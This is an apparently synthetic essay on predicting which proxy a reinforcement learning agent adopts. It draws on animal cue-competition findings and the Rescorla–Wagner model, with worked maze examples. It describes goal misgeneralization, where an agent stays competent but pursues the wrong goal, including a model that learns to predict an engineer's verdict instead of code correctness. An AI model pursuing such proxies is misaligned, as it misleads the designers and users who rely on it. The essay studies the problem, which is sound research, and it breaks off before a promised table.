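# Predicting which proxy an agent will latch onto using theories of cue competition

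## The question and its terms

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action for every observation. Trained policies often behave as if they were pursuing a particular goal, and designers would like to know beforehand what that goal will be. This is hard to predict because several features of a training environment usually occur together with reward, and a policy that tracks any one of them can score equally well. Psychologists have studied a closely related problem in animals, called cue competition, for about a century and have formal models of it. How well those models apply to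 artificial agents is an open question.

An agent is trained in mazes on an eight-by-eight grid, with a new maze each episode and a red cross somewhere in every one. It receives +1 for reaching the cross and loses 0.1 for every other move, so an eleven-move route totals zero and a shorter one totals more than zero. Suppose that after three million steps the agent reliably walks straight to the cross. If it is then placed in a maze with a blue cross and a red diamond, which will it approach? In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) built these mazes and this reward scheme to study this kind of choice.

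The training record does not show which proxy an agent has learned. If one policy is guided by redness and another by cross shape, and the only red thing in every training maze is also the only cross, both policies take the same route and collect the same total reward. The training algorithm works on observations, actions and rewards, and these are identical for both policies.

Neither more mazes of the same kind nor a test on fresh ones would help. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes this point with a toy task of telling pictures of stars from moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left. The moons are always in the other two corners and are smaller than the stars. A rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would solve the task, so no test drawn from the same source can tell the three rules apart.

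### Why reward leaves the goal open

The training distribution is the set of situations that training draws from, with their frequencies. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if, under every distribution used in training, the two goals have the same set of optimal policies. The paper proves that if the goals also diverge badly somewhere outside training, then a training method that may return any fully capable agent may return one that pursues the wrong goal there. Its example is a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's verdicts. If the engineer never errs during training, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer will say" are both optimal. The two goals require different labels for code whose bugs are too subtle for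 the engineer to notice.

The word "any" matters in that proof because real training methods favor some of the policies that fit over others. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization* that when two solutions are equally good, the one training reaches depends on inductive biases, which are the built-in leanings of the network and the algorithm, and on chance, such as the network's random starting values. A theory of goal choice has to describe those biases, but chance limits how well it can predict. If the same training with a different random start yields a different goal, the best possible forecast is a probability.

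An agent can learn the wrong goal even when some training levels distinguish it from the true one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) sort training levels (individual mazes, say) by whether they could expose a policy that follows the wrong goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal does clearly worse on the true one, and non-distinguishing if every such policy is also optimal for the true goal. Suppose the total reward on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, distinguishing levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of training, and training settles on some policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. A policy that follows the wrong goal everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so it loses at most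 $\alpha$ on average. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training could therefore settle on that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say this shows only that the outcome is possible, since they do not model inductive bias.

A proxy is a feature that goes with reward in training but is not what the designer wants the agent to pursue. Which feature is the proxy therefore depends on what the designer wants. If an agent is rewarded for collecting red crosses in a set of mazes, redness is the proxy if the designer wants it to collect crosses, and shape is the proxy if the designer wants it to collect red things.

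Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a proxy there. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from a capability failure. An agent that bumps into walls when objects look unfamiliar has lost its capability, but one that moves efficiently through the maze to the wrong object has not. The second failure can be worse, because a competent agent can reach bad outcomes that a confused one would not. Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralization as behavior that earns low reward in the new environment and is more probable under a model of an agent seeking a reward than under a model of a device following a fixed rule. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to do the intended task in the new setting with at most a little tuning, because otherwise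 its failure to do so would not be evidence about its goals.

All of this can happen even when the reward is correct. In the maze, the designer may have wanted the agent to reach red crosses and rewarded it for doing so.

### Reading a goal off behaviour

"Takes as its goal" needs a testable meaning. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it amounts to performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the agent internally represents the goal or desires it. In the maze, testing this means separating the features and recording where the agent goes. Brown and Young form all 276 possible pairs from 24 objects (six shapes in four colours), such as a blue cross and a red diamond. They run the agent in 100 mazes for each pair and count how often it reaches each object first and how often it reaches neither within 200 steps. These frequencies define the agent's preference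 between the two objects.

The definition is minimal and open to several objections. A choice from one pair reveals little, because an agent that walks to the blue cross might be following crosses, blue things, or anything that is not a diamond. Only its choices across many other pairs can narrow this down. Whether goals can be inferred from behaviour at all is also disputed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) traces the practice to philosophers such as Davidson, Lewis and Dennett and to the economics of rational choice, where assigning goals to an agent was justified because it predicts and explains what the agent does. The paper also cites Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that formal measures built on this idea work poorly when goals are coarse or underspecified.

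*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) argues that an observer who knows what an AI system maximizes may still be unable to predict what it will do, because the prediction also depends on the system's beliefs. In one example, a system that chooses treatments has learned the exact effect of each one on its patients, and doctors now want to use it for people who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper constructs two internal models of the world that agree on everything observed so far but disagree about which treatment is best for people taking that drug.

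Predicting which object the agent will approach in the maze doesn't require deciding whether a goal or a belief led it there. If that question is left open, however, the frequencies don't support confident claims about situations very unlike the ones in the test.

### Salience, predictive validity and redundancy

A cue is any feature of the input that a learner could use to predict an outcome. Learning theorists describe cues by a few properties, and the argument about proxies depends on distinguishing between them.

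Predictive validity is how reliably a cue signals the outcome. Lights in a shop window are a fair sign that the shop is open, but they sometimes mislead because the cleaner comes early on some mornings. An unlocked door is a better sign. Machine-learning researchers call this reliability "predictivity". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) measures it, for tasks with two equally common classes, as the probability that the cue alone gives the right label, so a cue that scores 0.5 is no better than guessing and one that scores 1 is always right.

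Salience is how readily a learner learns about a cue, apart from how well the cue predicts. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, give the example of a squirrel that finds fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape, which in one season also has a distinctive smell. Both cues predict the fruit equally well that season, but the smell is easier to notice, so the squirrel learns to follow it. Sosa and Treviño divide salience into a part that comes from the physical cue (its intensity, its contrast with the surroundings) and a part that comes from experience, since a cue that has reliably preceded important events attracts more attention afterwards. The nearest machine-learning term is availability, which Hermann and colleagues use to mean how easily a network can extract and use a feature.

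Redundancy is the degree to which two cues carry the same information about the outcome. On an upright traffic light the red lamp is always at the top, so colour and position are fully redundant. A driver could rely on either cue for years without anyone noticing which, until the driver came to a light mounted horizontally.

Hermann and colleagues use "redundancy" to mean the repetition or enlargement of a single feature, such as an object that covers more of an image. "Replication" is a better word for this, since it involves only one cue and redundancy is a relation between two. Replication acts like a rise in salience. If a shopkeeper hangs ten "closed" signs instead of one, passers-by get no new information, but fewer of them will try the door.

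In the opening maze, redness and cross shape both have a predictive validity of 1 and are fully redundant, so neither validity nor redundancy can favour one feature over the other. Only salience, or something the agent learned before it saw a red cross, could do that.

### Two candidate answers

One answer comes from the psychology of learning. In *Selectivity in associative learning*, Boddez, Haesen and colleagues (2014) describe cue competition as occurring when a learner poorly learns or expresses a cue's relation to an outcome because another predictor was present in training. The best-known explanation, which the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 put into an equation, is that cues share a limited supply of prediction error, the difference between the outcome and what all the cues present jointly predicted. At the start of training, the reward is entirely unpredicted, so redness and cross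 shape both gain strength as predictors, and the more salient one gains faster. Once they fully predict the reward together, no error remains and neither gains any more, so the slower cue stays weak however long training continues. On this account, the agent should approach the object with the more salient feature, unless earlier training had already made the other feature a good predictor.

Deep-learning researchers tend to answer instead that networks learn the simplest rule that fits the data well enough. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) makes this exact by counting bits. Each rule's total is the length of its own description plus the length of the corrections needed where it predicts the training data badly, and the learner should end up with the rule whose total is smallest. A simple but unreliable feature can have the smallest total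 when data are scarce but not when they are plentiful, because the corrections grow with the number of examples while the rule's description stays the same length. In the maze neither rule needs correcting, so the network should learn the one with the shorter description. Many people would guess that this is the colour rule, because colour can be read off a single pixel while shape takes many, but confirming it would require measuring both descriptions for the network in question.

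The two accounts will often predict the same winner, since simple features tend to be quick to learn. On a plain reading, they differ on replication, because enlarging a patch of red makes redness easier to learn without shortening the rule "go to red". They also differ on history, because an agent that has already learned to seek crosses has little prediction error left to drive learning about redness, however simple redness is. But Marty and colleagues let the length of a description depend on the learner, including any knowledge its learning algorithm already contains. Simplicity defined that way could account for both effects, but it would then be hard to distinguish from salience.

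Either theory is useful only if it predicts which feature will win from measurements made before the test. Otherwise, one can call whichever feature won "salient" or "simple" and be right every time. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, make a related complaint about explanations of why networks generalize well. Classical theory has theorems that link the simplicity of a whole class of models to good generalization. Newer accounts use "simplicity" for properties of individual models, such as small weights or a short description, for which no such theorem exists. The paper argues that using the familiar word hides a substantive assumption. It is about generalization rather than the choice between colour and shape, but in both cases the remedy is to specify the measure of simplicity and compute it beforehand.

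Salience has the same weakness. In the Rescorla–Wagner model it is a number that sets the speed of learning about a cue, and the neuroscience paper *Cortical recruitment determines learning dynamics and strategy* calls its neural basis elusive. Researchers commonly estimate salience from the learning it is supposed to explain. Sosa and Treviño suggest that the cleanest measure of its physical part is the response after the very first pairing of a new cue with an outcome, before experience has altered anything, but they concede that a single data point has little statistical power. The difficulty is smaller with artificial agents. An experimenter can train one fresh copy of a network on mazes where only colour predicts reward and another on mazes where only shape does, measure how long each takes to learn, and repeat this with as many random starts as the budget allows, all before any agent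 encounters a red cross.

Langosco and colleagues expect a learned proxy to correlate with the intended objective in training and to be easier to learn, perhaps because it uses simpler features or brings reward more often along the way. This is sensible advice on where to look for trouble, but it does not rank redness against cross shape. Brown and Young set the stricter task of predicting, from a description of the training alone, how often the agent will reach each object in each pair. For the opening case, that means predicting in how many of 100 test mazes the agent will reach the blue cross, before running any of them.

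## Experiments on animals and people

A 1961 pigeon experiment posed nearly the same problem as the maze. In *Attention in the Pigeon*, the psychologist George Reynolds trained two hungry birds to peck at a lit key. When the key showed a white triangle on a red background, pecking sometimes produced grain. When it showed a white circle on a green background, pecking produced nothing. Both birds learned to peck at the first display and not the second. Red and the triangle always appeared together, so they were fully redundant, as redness and cross shape were in the maze. Reynolds then showed each of the four elements separately, without giving food. One bird pecked almost only at the triangle and the other almost only at red.

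Both birds received the same training, so anyone who used it to predict a single winning cue would have been wrong about one of them. The birds may have differed in eyesight, in earlier learning, or in where they happened to look during the first few rewarded trials. Training runs of artificial agents can differ in a similar way. Two birds are too few to show how often pigeons in general would choose red. Psychologists have continued to study Reynolds's question, and *La atención en humanos según Reynolds* (2015) examined it in people.

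Other experiments looked for factors that push most animals the same way.

### Salience

Ivan Pavlov, who studied learned salivation in dogs, reported that intensity is one such factor. Kamin (1967) recounts in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* that Pavlov repeatedly presented a strong stimulus and a weak one together, followed by a reward. The weak stimulus alone then produced no response, although dogs could learn about it when it was the only signal. This is called overshadowing, meaning that a cue trained together with another ends up weaker than if it had been trained alone. Kamin cautioned that intensity might not have been the whole cause, because summaries of the Russian records showed that some of the dogs had already learned about the stronger stimulus in earlier experiments.

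Kamin therefore tried it with rats that had no such history. A hungry rat pressed a bar for food. Four times in each two-hour session a three-minute signal came on and ended in a half-second electric shock, whatever the rat was doing. Rats that fear a signal stop pressing while it lasts, so Kamin counted the presses during the signal ($B$) and in the three minutes before it ($A$) and computed

$$\text{suppression ratio} = \frac{B}{A+B}.$$

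A ratio of .50 means that the signal had no effect, and a ratio of 0 means that the rat stopped pressing altogether.

Rats learned about both a light and an 80-decibel noise when the two together signaled a shock. After sixteen shocks the median ratio was .05 for the light alone and .25 for the noise alone. When Kamin lowered the noise to 50 decibels, rats learned almost nothing about it. After eight shocks the ratio was .03 for the light and .42 for the noise. When Kamin then trained such rats with the faint noise alone, they learned about it no faster than rats that had never heard it.

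Kamin's explanation was that the rats learned about the light so quickly that little was left to learn by the time they could have begun to fear the faint noise. In separate groups trained with one signal each, fear of the light was complete by the fifth trial, when fear of the 50-decibel noise had barely begun. Fear of the 80-decibel noise grew almost as fast as fear of the light. Alternatively, the rats may not have noticed the faint noise beside the light.

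The two explanations predict different effects from a stronger shock. A stronger shock makes rats learn about every signal within a few trials, so the light loses its lead, but it doesn't make the noise any louder. When Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes without changing the light or noise, the overshadowing disappeared, and rats almost completely stopped pressing when they heard the faint noise alone.

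Kamin concluded that overshadowing can be predicted from how fast separate groups learn about each cue. An experimenter could try to predict a network's proxy the same way, by training fresh copies on each cue separately. The evidence for this method is encouraging but limited. Kamin offered the learning speeds as an explanation after seeing the first overshadowing result, and only the strong-shock experiment tested a prediction made beforehand. He also wrote that he couldn't yet say how much faster learning about one cue must be for it to overshadow another. Nicholas Mackintosh also studied rats in *Overshadowing and Stimulus Intensity* (1976) and found that the amount of overshadowing depended on the relative intensity of the two cues.

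How strongly an animal learns about a cue depends on the outcome that follows as well as on the cue's intensity. John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed this in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (1966). Their rats drank sweetened water, and every lick set off a flash and a click. Some of the rats later became ill from X-rays or a toxin, and others received shocks to the feet. Garcia and Koelling then tested the cues separately, offering sweet water without the flash and click, and plain water with them. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but drank the plain water with the flash and click. The rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

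The same set of cues thus produced opposite winners when only the outcome changed. A table that gave each cue a single salience value would have predicted the wrong cue for about half the rats. Kamin's method can handle this if the experimenter measures learning speed with the same outcome that the joint training will use, since speeds measured with shock would poorly predict what a rat will learn from nausea.

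### Predictive validity

*Stimulus Selection in Animal Discrimination Learning* (Wagner, Logan, Haberlandt and Price, 1968) tested whether a bright light that often preceded an outcome such as food would gain control of behaviour regardless of what other cues were present, as it would if only salience mattered. The experiments used rats and rabbits. Every trial presented a light together with one of two tones, and half of all trials ended in the outcome. In one group, each tone came before the outcome half the time, so the tones were no more informative than the light. In the other group, the outcome always followed one tone and never followed the other.

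| Trial | Uninformative tones | Informative tones |
|---|---|---|
| Light with first tone | outcome on 50% of trials | outcome on 100% of trials |
| Light with second tone | outcome on 50% of trials | outcome on 0% of trials |
| All trials with light | outcome on 50% of trials | outcome on 50% of trials |

The light was equally intense in both groups and was followed by the outcome equally often. Yet animals in the first group responded strongly to the light alone, while those in the second responded weakly. The response depended on how well the light predicted the outcome compared with the cues that accompanied it, which is why psychologists call the result the relative validity effect.

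A feature's own correlation with reward is therefore not enough to predict whether an agent will adopt it as a proxy. A feature that accompanies reward only half the time may still gain considerable control over behavior if no better predictor is available, and may lose most of that control once one is added. The size of the effect is harder to predict. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026), a program that simulates such experiments, lets users set different learning speeds for trials with and without the outcome, partly to accommodate relative validity.

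### Earlier learning

In the overshadowing experiments, the light had an advantage because it was easier to learn about. In his best-known experiments, Kamin gave one cue an advantage by training it first. Rats received sixteen shocks signalled by the 80-decibel noise alone, then eight signalled by the noise and light together, and Kamin then tested them with the light. He compared them with rats that had the same joint training but different experience before it. Each group had between 8 and 20 rats.

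| Training, in order | Median ratio for light alone |
|---|---|
| 8 trials of noise and light | .05 |
| 16 of noise, then 8 of noise and light | .45 |
| 8 of noise and light, then 16 of noise | .25 |
| 24 of noise only | .44 |

Rats that had started with the noise responded to the light no more than rats for which the light had never preceded a shock. This effect is called blocking. A learner learns little about a cue because it is presented with another cue that was trained earlier and already predicts the outcome. In *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin also swapped the roles of the two signals, and earlier training with the light blocked learning about the noise.

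The amount of blocking depended on how much the rats had already learned about the noise. Four trials with the noise instead of sixteen gave a ratio of .26 for the light, about halfway between full learning and none. If Kamin taught the rats that the noise no longer meant shock before he added the light, the blocking disappeared. More joint training did not reduce blocking, and the ratio was still .45 after 24 joint trials instead of eight. In this procedure, longer training would therefore not have moved control from the old cue to the new one.

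Kamin's rats noticed a change when the light was first added to the noise. This ruled out the simple form of his initial idea, that the noise held their attention and kept them from noticing the light. Among 153 rats that had already had sixteen noise trials, the median ratio rose from .02 to .15 on the first trial with both. The rats also learned a little from that trial. In a more sensitive test, which measured how fast rats could later learn about the light alone, one joint trial helped as much as eight, so the other seven had added nothing detectable.

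Kamin suspected that the light was blocked because the noise already predicted the shock perfectly, which made the light redundant. He therefore made the light informative by raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when he added the light to the noise, so that the light now signaled a more severe shock than the noise had predicted. The ratio for the light fell to .14, which means that the rats had learned about it. A severe shock throughout both phases did not have this effect (the ratio was .36), so the learning depended on the change in the shock. To explain these results, Kamin proposed that rats learn only when the outcome surprises them, an idea that later researchers modeled as prediction error.

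A less famous experiment in the series bears even more directly on goal misgeneralization. Kamin gave rats trials in which shock followed the noise and light together, mixed with trials in which the noise came alone and no shock followed, so only the light distinguished the two kinds of trial. Rats without earlier training learned to tell them apart within sixteen trials, and their ratio for the light was .13. Rats that had first learned to fear the noise showed no sign of doing so in the same number of trials, and afterwards they did not respond to the light at all.

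Over the sixteen trials, earlier learning affected the rats' fear more than the cues' predictive validity did. A longer series might well have ended differently, since each noise without a shock should have weakened the rats' fear of the noise. But the experiment suggests that adding a few situations that separate a proxy from the intended goal may have very different effects depending on whether the designer adds them at the start of training or after the agent has come to rely on the proxy.

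Salience and earlier learning were also hard to separate. Kamin varied the loudness of the first-trained noise, and the ratio for the light was .21 with a 50-decibel noise, .34 with 60 decibels and .42 with 80. Louder noises apparently blocked more, but the rats had also learned less about the quieter noise before the light was added, which would reduce blocking in any case. Kamin warned against attributing the result to loudness itself.

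### Blocking in people

Psychologists have found blocking in people too, usually by giving them made-up problems about what causes an outcome. Thorwart and Livesey (2016) describe a standard version in *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes*. A participant plays the doctor of a patient with allergies and learns that apples cause a reaction. Later the patient reacts to a meal of apples and beans, and also to a meal of carrots and dates. Participants tend to rate beans as less likely to cause the reaction than carrots or dates, though all three have preceded a reaction equally often.

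Blocking in people looks like Kamin's result, but people could also arrive at it by reasoning. Suppose two allergenic foods together cause a worse reaction than one. If apples with beans cause the same reaction as apples alone, then beans are harmless. Experimenters have tested this explanation by telling participants whether effects add up, or by showing them examples. Thorwart and Livesey report that blocking was stronger when participants believed that effects add up.

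People's beliefs about how cues and outcomes are causally related also affect how they rate the cues. Waldmann and Holyoak showed participants the same cues followed by the same outcomes, but some participants understood the cues as possible causes of an effect and others understood them as symptoms of a disease. Those who understood them as symptoms rated the later-added cue higher. Thorwart and Livesey point out that this experiment lacked the comparison cues needed to measure blocking, but later experiments that manipulated people's causal beliefs found effects on blocking.

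So a list of which cues preceded which outcomes is not enough to predict what people will learn. Thorwart and Livesey think a simple learning mechanism may still be involved, with what people know changing its inputs or outputs. Others have concluded that reasoning explains the results without any such mechanism. The human experiments therefore support the conditioning models less strongly than their resemblance to Kamin's rat experiments suggests.

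### The failures to replicate blocking

In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) reported fifteen experiments on mice and rats in Leuven and Los Angeles. None produced a statistically significant blocking effect, although Kamin had called blocking "robust, and easily reproducible" half a century earlier. The researchers had set out to find a reliable procedure for studying blocking, and some of them had obtained the effect before.

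The fifteen experiments differed in design from Kamin's main comparison. The blocking group learned that cue A predicted the outcome, and the control group learned this about another cue, B. Both groups then received A together with a new cue, X, and were tested with X alone. The first fourteen experiments followed published procedures more or less closely. For the last one, the team registered its plan in advance and copied a published experiment as exactly as it could, using 60 rats, which gave an estimated chance of over 90% of detecting an effect of the published size. Together, the results of the fifteen experiments were nearly eight times as probable if there was no blocking effect as if there was one.

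When Maes and colleagues added eleven blocking tests from their own earlier publications, the combined evidence favoured a real effect by more than 100 to 1, and they did not conclude that blocking does not exist. They suspect that unsuccessful experiments tended to go unpublished and that some successful ones had poor control groups. In Kamin's main comparison, the control rats skipped the first phase and so received sixteen fewer shocks. Rats that have had many shocks may react less to new ones, which alone could make the light look blocked.

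Kamin's other data partly answer this objection. He reported that earlier training with the noise did not slow later learning about the light when the light appeared alone. It should have slowed that learning if the rats had merely become used to shocks. His third group also learned more about the light than the blocked rats did, despite receiving as many shocks. However, the gap was smaller (.25 against .45), and the third group had been exposed to the light before most of its shocks.

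Soto (2018), in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that most of the failures were to be expected. In ten of the fifteen experiments, A and X were both sounds. Several newer models assume that animals tend to treat similar stimuli as a single whole when they occur together. What a rat has learned about A then does not carry over to the combination as blocking requires, so blocking is weaker. In three other experiments, the control animals hardly responded to X, so the blocked animals could not respond much less. Neither explanation covers the remaining two experiments, both on mice.

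For those two, Soto suggested that the mice found tones much more salient than lights, so that a light could not easily block a tone. He cited experiments in which blocking was weaker when the added cue was the more salient one. He also cited *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* by Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016), in which a light blocked a sound in mice only if training continued well after responding to the light had levelled off.

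In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* (2018), Maes, Krypotos and colleagues rejected most of this. They had obtained blocking with two sounds in earlier work. The models Soto relied on predict no blocking at all only if similar cues merge completely, and they don't specify in advance when that will happen. Two of the three models also predict weak responding to X, but the animals in most of the experiments responded strongly. Bad luck was an unlikely explanation too, because each of the ten experiments with two sounds had at least a 70% chance of detecting an effect of the size found in similar published work, so the chance that all ten would miss it was below 0.01%.

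That last figure depends on the published effects being accurate. If unsuccessful experiments went unpublished, as Maes and colleagues suspect, the published effects are probably too large and the true chance of detection was lower. The failures would then be less surprising statistically, but they would still show that blocking is less dependable than the published results suggested.

The two sides agree that salience affects blocking, but the reply shows why that does not yet help much. A salient first cue should block a weaker added cue more effectively, but it should also overshadow the added cue in the control group, leaving no difference between the groups. Something like this seems to have happened in the exact replication. Neither group of rats responded to X, a light, although both learned about it within a day once Maes and colleagues presented it alone with food. The sound had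 apparently suppressed learning about the light regardless of what the rats had learned before.

It would be wrong to treat all of cue competition as equally doubtful because of this dispute.

 

Soto points out that the models of the 1970s rested on several findings, including overshadowing and relative validity. The fifteen experiments tested only one of these findings. The dispute still weakens the case for predicting a learner's choice from its history alone, because nobody can yet list the conditions under which an earlier-trained cue will prevent learning about a later one.

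### Training conditions and agency

Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) list experiments with thirsty rats in which overshadowing faded with longer training, longer cues, closely spaced trials, or cues that only weakly predicted the outcome. Several of these conditions are normal in machine learning, where training is long and episodes follow each other without a break. If artificial agents resembled rats in this respect, competition between their cues might be weaker than the classic experiments suggest.

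A more basic difference is that nothing Kamin's rats did affected whether the shock came, whereas a reinforcement learning agent in a maze gets its reward by acting. Kamin mentions that a colleague, H. M. Jenkins, got very similar results with pigeons that worked for food, so blocking does not seem to require a passive learner. But acting may still change how strongly cues compete.

Cues compete less when training conditions are poor, for instance when trials are crowded together. In a 2021 bioRxiv preprint, *Agency Rescues Competition for Credit Assignment Among Predictive Cues from Adverse Learning Conditions*, Kang, Reverte and colleagues found that competition returned under such conditions if rats had agency over the learning experience. Artificial agents also act for their rewards, so agency might counteract the effect of crowded training in them too. But the study does not establish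 why agency restores competition in rats, so it gives no firm reason to expect the same in a network, whose training algorithm may treat chosen and unchosen experience identically.

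## What associative learning models predict

Overshadowing depends on salience and blocking depends on earlier learning, but Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner showed in 1972 that one equation predicts both. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, called the Rescorla-Wagner model the most influential theory of associative learning. Given the salience of redness and cross shape and the learner's history, one can use the model to calculate how strongly each feature will predict reward after any number of trials.

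### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

After each trial, the rule changes the strength of every cue $i$ that was present by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big).$$

- $V_i$ is the cue's associative strength, meaning how strongly it predicts the outcome. It starts at 0 for a new cue and becomes negative if the cue signals that an expected outcome will not come.
- $\Delta V_i$ is the change in that strength on one trial.
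- $\alpha_i$ is the cue's salience, between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a learning rate, also between 0 and 1, that depends on the outcome.
- $\lambda$ is the total strength that the outcome can support. It is larger for a stronger outcome and 0 on a trial without one.
- $\sum_j V_j$ is the summed strength of all the cues present on the trial, so the bracket is the prediction error.

In earlier theories, each cue's update depended on the difference between $\lambda$ and that cue's own strength, so every cue that always precedes the outcome ends at full strength, whatever other cues accompany it. Cues compete in the Rescorla–Wagner model only because they share one error.

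Suppose that redness has a salience of 0.4 and cross shape a salience of 0.1, that $\beta$ is 0.5, and that reaching a red cross supports a total strength of 1. On the first trial the agent predicts nothing, so the error is 1. Redness gains 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2 and shape gains 0.05. The error on the second trial is 0.75, and the gains are 0.15 and 0.0375. Each trial removes a quarter of the remaining error, and redness always gains four times as much as shape. When the error runs out, redness has a strength of 0.8 and shape 0.2. In general, cues that start at zero and always appear together end at

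$$V_i = \lambda\,\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}.$$

Shape alone would have reached 0.40 after ten trials and 0.99 after a hundred. With redness present, it never passes 0.2, an effect called overshadowing. Redness also ends up below the 1 it would have reached alone, but this may not happen in rats. *A Model for Pavlovian Learning* (Pearce and Hall, 1980) cites experiments by Nicholas Mackintosh which suggest that when two cues differ greatly in salience, the stronger one overshadows the weaker and is itself learned as well as it would be alone.

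Kamin found that a stronger shock abolished overshadowing. He thought the stronger shock sped up all learning and so removed the light's lead. In the model, however, speeding up all learning equally leaves the split at four to one, because the learning rate $\beta$ does not appear in the formula for the final strengths. The model can explain Kamin's finding only through $\lambda$. If a stronger shock supports more total strength, a fifth of that larger total may be enough to stop a rat from pressing the bar.

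Replicating a cue increases its share of the total associative strength. If each maze contains four copies of the cross shape, each with a salience of 0.1, the copies together gain strength as fast as redness and end with half the total. Sixteen copies end with 0.8 of it. But the copies divide this strength among them, so each of the four holds only 0.125. An agent trained with four copies and tested with one should therefore respond to shape less than an agent trained with a single copy, which holds 0.2.

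To illustrate blocking, suppose that cues A and B are equally salient, with $\alpha\beta = 0.2$ for both. The learner first has five trials with A alone. Each trial removes a fifth of the error, so A's strength reaches $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.672$. B then joins A, and the two share the remaining error of 0.328 equally. B ends at 0.164, compared with 0.5 if the two had started together. With sixteen trials of A alone, B would have ended at 0.014. The model thus predicts partial blocking after short pretraining and nearly complete blocking after long pretraining, as Kamin found with his rats. Further joint training does not strengthen B because no error is left.

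The model also predicts how long a head start a less salient cue needs to finish ahead of a more salient one, and few verbal theories of goal choice are that exact. With the original saliences of 0.4 for redness and 0.1 for shape, and $\beta$ at 0.5, shape needs ten trials alone to finish ahead of redness (0.521 against 0.479). With nine, it finishes just behind (0.496 against 0.504).

The Rescorla-Wagner model makes exact predictions about associative strength, but not about behaviour. *HeiDI* (Honey, Dwyer and Iliescu, 2020) notes that Rescorla and Wagner assumed only that a cue with more strength produces more responding. Strengths of 0.8 for the red diamond and 0.2 for the blue cross therefore imply that the agent should go to the diamond more often, but not that it will do so in 80 of 100 mazes.

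Which animals appear to have learned an association better can depend on the behaviour the experimenter measures. Honey and colleagues describe an experiment in which a lever slid into a rat's cage just before sugar water arrived. Some rats mostly handled the lever, and others mostly poked their noses into where the sugar water would appear. The first group had learned the association better if judged by lever handling, but the second group had if judged by nose pokes. A single number for associative strength cannot produce both results, so a forecast about an agent needs to specify the behaviour as well as the cue.

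### When training separates the cues

Engineers arrived at the same arithmetic by another route. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a rule for training a simple network that multiplies each input $x_i$ by an adjustable weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If the correct output is $z$, the rule changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\Big(z - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Sutton and Barto (1981), in *Toward a modern theory of adaptive networks*, pointed out the match with Rescorla and Wagner. Let $x_i$ be 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent, read $z$ as $\lambda$ and $w_i$ as $V_i$, and the two rules coincide for equally salient cues. For unequal ones, let a present cue have the input $\sqrt{\alpha_i}$ instead of 1. Its contribution to the output then changes in proportion to $\alpha_i$, as in the conditioning model. It follows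 that doubling the size of an input quadruples its salience, whereas adding a second copy only doubles it.

The Widrow–Hoff rule takes small steps that reduce the squared error, and this determines where long training ends. The average change in a cue's strength is

$$\alpha_i\,\beta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[x_i\Big(\lambda - \sum_j x_j V_j\Big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over training trials and $x_i$ is again 1 or 0. Learning settles when this is zero for every cue. Because $\alpha_i$ and $\beta$ multiply the whole expression, they cancel, leaving

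$$\mathbb{E}\Big[x_i\Big(\lambda - \sum_j x_j V_j\Big)\Big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Differentiating the mean squared error with respect to each strength and setting the result to zero gives these same conditions. The settled strengths are therefore the least-squares weights, which predict the outcome with the smallest mean squared error, and salience does not affect them. *Equilibria of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Danks, 2003) also examines where the rule settles.

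Perfectly redundant cues are the exception. If A and B always appear together, the conditions fix only the sum of their strengths, so any split with that sum fits the data equally well. Every joint trial changes $V_A/\alpha_A$ and $V_B/\alpha_B$ by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. The split therefore depends on the cues' starting strengths, which reflect earlier learning, and on their saliences, $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$.

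A few trials that separate the cues leave only one least-squares solution. Suppose redness is the proxy and shape is what the designer wants the agent to pursue. On nine trials in ten, the agent meets a red cross and gets a reward. On the rest, it meets a red object of another shape and gets nothing. The least-squares weights are then 0 for redness and 1 for shape. The table gives the average strengths for $\beta = 0.5$ when redness is more salient and when shape is more salient.

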